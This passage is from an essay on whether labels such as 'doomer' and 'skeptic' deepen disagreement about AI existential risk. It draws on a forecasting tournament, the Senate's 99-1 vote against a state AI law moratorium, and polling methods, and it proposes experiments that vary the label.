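The two groups hardly converged. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, so the worried group still thought the catastrophe was more than 150 times as likely. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard. Even one of the strongest cruxes, the questions whose answers could change participants' estimates, would on average close only about 5% of the gap by 2030.

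Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of their disagreement. One reader noticed, however, that the sceptics' summary left out the first point on the worried group's list, that survival requires many things to go right. The groups also agreed about more than their estimates suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of very severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%.

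The worried group and the sceptics differed mostly about speed. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried group reasoned from the many large mammals that died out on most continents after humans, a cleverer species, arrived.

The institute used polite labels, "concerned" and "skeptic", and gave the two sides weeks to talk, yet the gap remained. This counts against the idea that they disagree mainly because they insult each other. Such an outcome isn't unusual when opponents work together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had tried adversarial collaboration said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

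The project can't separate the effect of a word from everything else. The institute didn't test whether participants did worse when put into groups called "doomers" and "deniers", and its results describe what people believed, not whether they liked each other. One finding does fit the fear of tribes: for both groups, learning whether their own peers had changed their minds would be among the most informative things. It is often sensible to learn from people you respect, but nobody in a camp will change their mind if everyone waits for the others to do so first.

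### The 99–1 vote

Labels haven't stopped people from forming alliances. In July 2025, the Senate voted to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. The moratorium's supporters included David Sacks, Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* names a Democrat, Maria Cantwell, and a Republican, Marsha Blackburn, as sponsors of the amendment that removed it.

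Outside the Senate, opponents of the moratorium on state AI enforcement included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. They could oppose it without agreeing about superintelligence. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that the Republican senators who broke with their party talked about deepfakes, jobs and the rights of states.

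The 99-1 vote exaggerates how much the senators agreed. Blackburn had earlier accepted a compromise with Ted Cruz, who was behind the moratorium, that would have shortened it to five years and exempted some state laws. When the deal collapsed, Cruz blamed China, California's governor and "transgender groups", among others, and then himself voted to remove the moratorium. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reports that Thom Tillis, the one senator who voted to keep it, opposed the whole budget bill.

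Timing is a bigger problem with citing the vote as proof that labels are harmless. The vote came a month before Sacks began attacking "doomers", when the White House had done little to make the word partisan. The November 2026 statement against Anthropic is a better example because the camps that signed it had been calling each other names for years, though drafting a law together would be stronger evidence.

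### Fear of being called a doomer

People might also keep quiet about AI risk because they don't want to be called doomers. If so, the word could do harm even without starting arguments. It would be hard to tell whether this happens, because there is no record of what people decide not to say.

In *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn’t feel like choosing options*, Masley (2026) describes noticing a related pressure on his own beliefs. His opinions about AI depended on "the type of guy I'd be if I held a given belief". He is cheerful, likes markets and thinks technology has made life far better, so he was drawn to the view that AI would make the world very strange but wouldn't endanger it. When he walked past a bookshop in Washington, the danger seemed shallow and unreal. He wanted to be someone who could discuss obscure philosophers over coffee, and he imagined that such a person wouldn't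 worry about rogue AI.

Masley compares this to filling a plate at a buffet, taking a little effective altruism and a little techno-optimism according to how the selection reflects on his taste. He doesn't think this is an adult way to form beliefs about the future, and suspects it would have led him to dismiss the danger of the world wars before they began. He resisted the habit once, as a teacher in early 2020, when he told his pupils to start taking their things home every day, about a week and a half before Covid closed the school. He hadn't wanted to be the "prophet of doom", but the trend was too obvious to ignore.

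His account is convincing, partly because it is unflattering, but it is more about avoiding a belief than keeping quiet about one. Nobody had to insult him, and he might have avoided gloomy beliefs even if the word "doomer" didn't exist, because they didn't suit the person he wanted to be. The word could make this worse by giving that unattractive type of guy a name and, through a 4chan meme, an image. It could also attract people who like to think that they alone can face the truth. The labels might therefore push different people towards opposite beliefs without changing the average belief very much.

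Many people have spoken up despite the labels. "Doomer" was already a familiar insult when 1,100 AI company employees asked for help with pacing development in 2026, and when Senator Cruz spoke up after them. But it is easier to speak up as a senator or in a large group than as a junior engineer in a meeting. In an office where most people are worried about AI, the pressure may work the other way, and someone who thinks the danger is small may stay quiet.

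Pollsters can measure opinions that people hide by giving half of their respondents four harmless statements and asking only how many they agree with. The other half get the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "AI could cause human extinction in my lifetime". If the first half agree with 1.9 statements on average and the second half with 2.4, about 50% must agree with the sensitive one, though nobody has had to admit it. If only 35% agree when asked directly, about 15% are hiding their opinion. To learn whether the label is responsible, the pollsters could ask the direct question with and without a mention of "doomers".

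### An experiment that varies the word

A good test of the whole claim would change only the label. Participants could read an article about an invented researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and wants independent safety tests. A third of them would read about "a researcher who is worried about AI", a third about "an AI safety advocate" and a third about "an AI doomer". Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of naming someone's group, and comparing the last two would show what an insulting name adds. Every version would have to state the 10% figure, because readers might otherwise take "doomer" to mean a higher number and react to that. A matching article about someone who wants faster development would show whether the effect depends on which side gets the label.

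Afterwards the participants would guess the researcher's opinions on topics the article didn't mention, such as nuclear power and copyright, and say how sure they were. If "doomer" made their guesses more confident and more alike, the label would have led them to see the researcher as part of a camp. They would also rate their feelings from 0 to 100, and choose between a conversation with someone like the researcher and a boring task of adjustable length.

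To test readers' reasoning, the experimenters could show them several of the researcher's arguments, some sound and some with a plain mistake, and measure whether the label made them less able to tell the good ones from the bad. Readers who rejected more of the arguments wouldn't necessarily be reasoning worse. Finally, pairs of participants with opposing views could try to agree on a rule for testing AI, with a small payment if they succeeded. Some pairs would know each other by a description of their views and others by a label.

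The experiment would need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups at the usual significance level, researchers need about 15.7/d² people in each group. That is about 390 for a difference of 0.2, and more than 21,000 for the 0.027 in the earlier example. A small study that found no effect on cooperation would therefore prove very little, though it could still show whether the word makes readers see camps or dislike people.

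One article also can't reproduce years of arguments on social media. Researchers could get closer by running an experiment on online forums where people already discuss AI. With the members' consent, software could replace "doomer", "decel" and similar labels with short descriptions on half of the forums for six months. The change would have to apply to whole forums rather than individual members, because someone who sees only the descriptions will still get angry replies from people who see the labels. The researchers could then compare how warmly members felt towards their opponents, how often they replied to them and whether anyone changed their mind. If the forums without the labels were just as bitter, the bitterness would have to come from something else, such as the disagreement itself.
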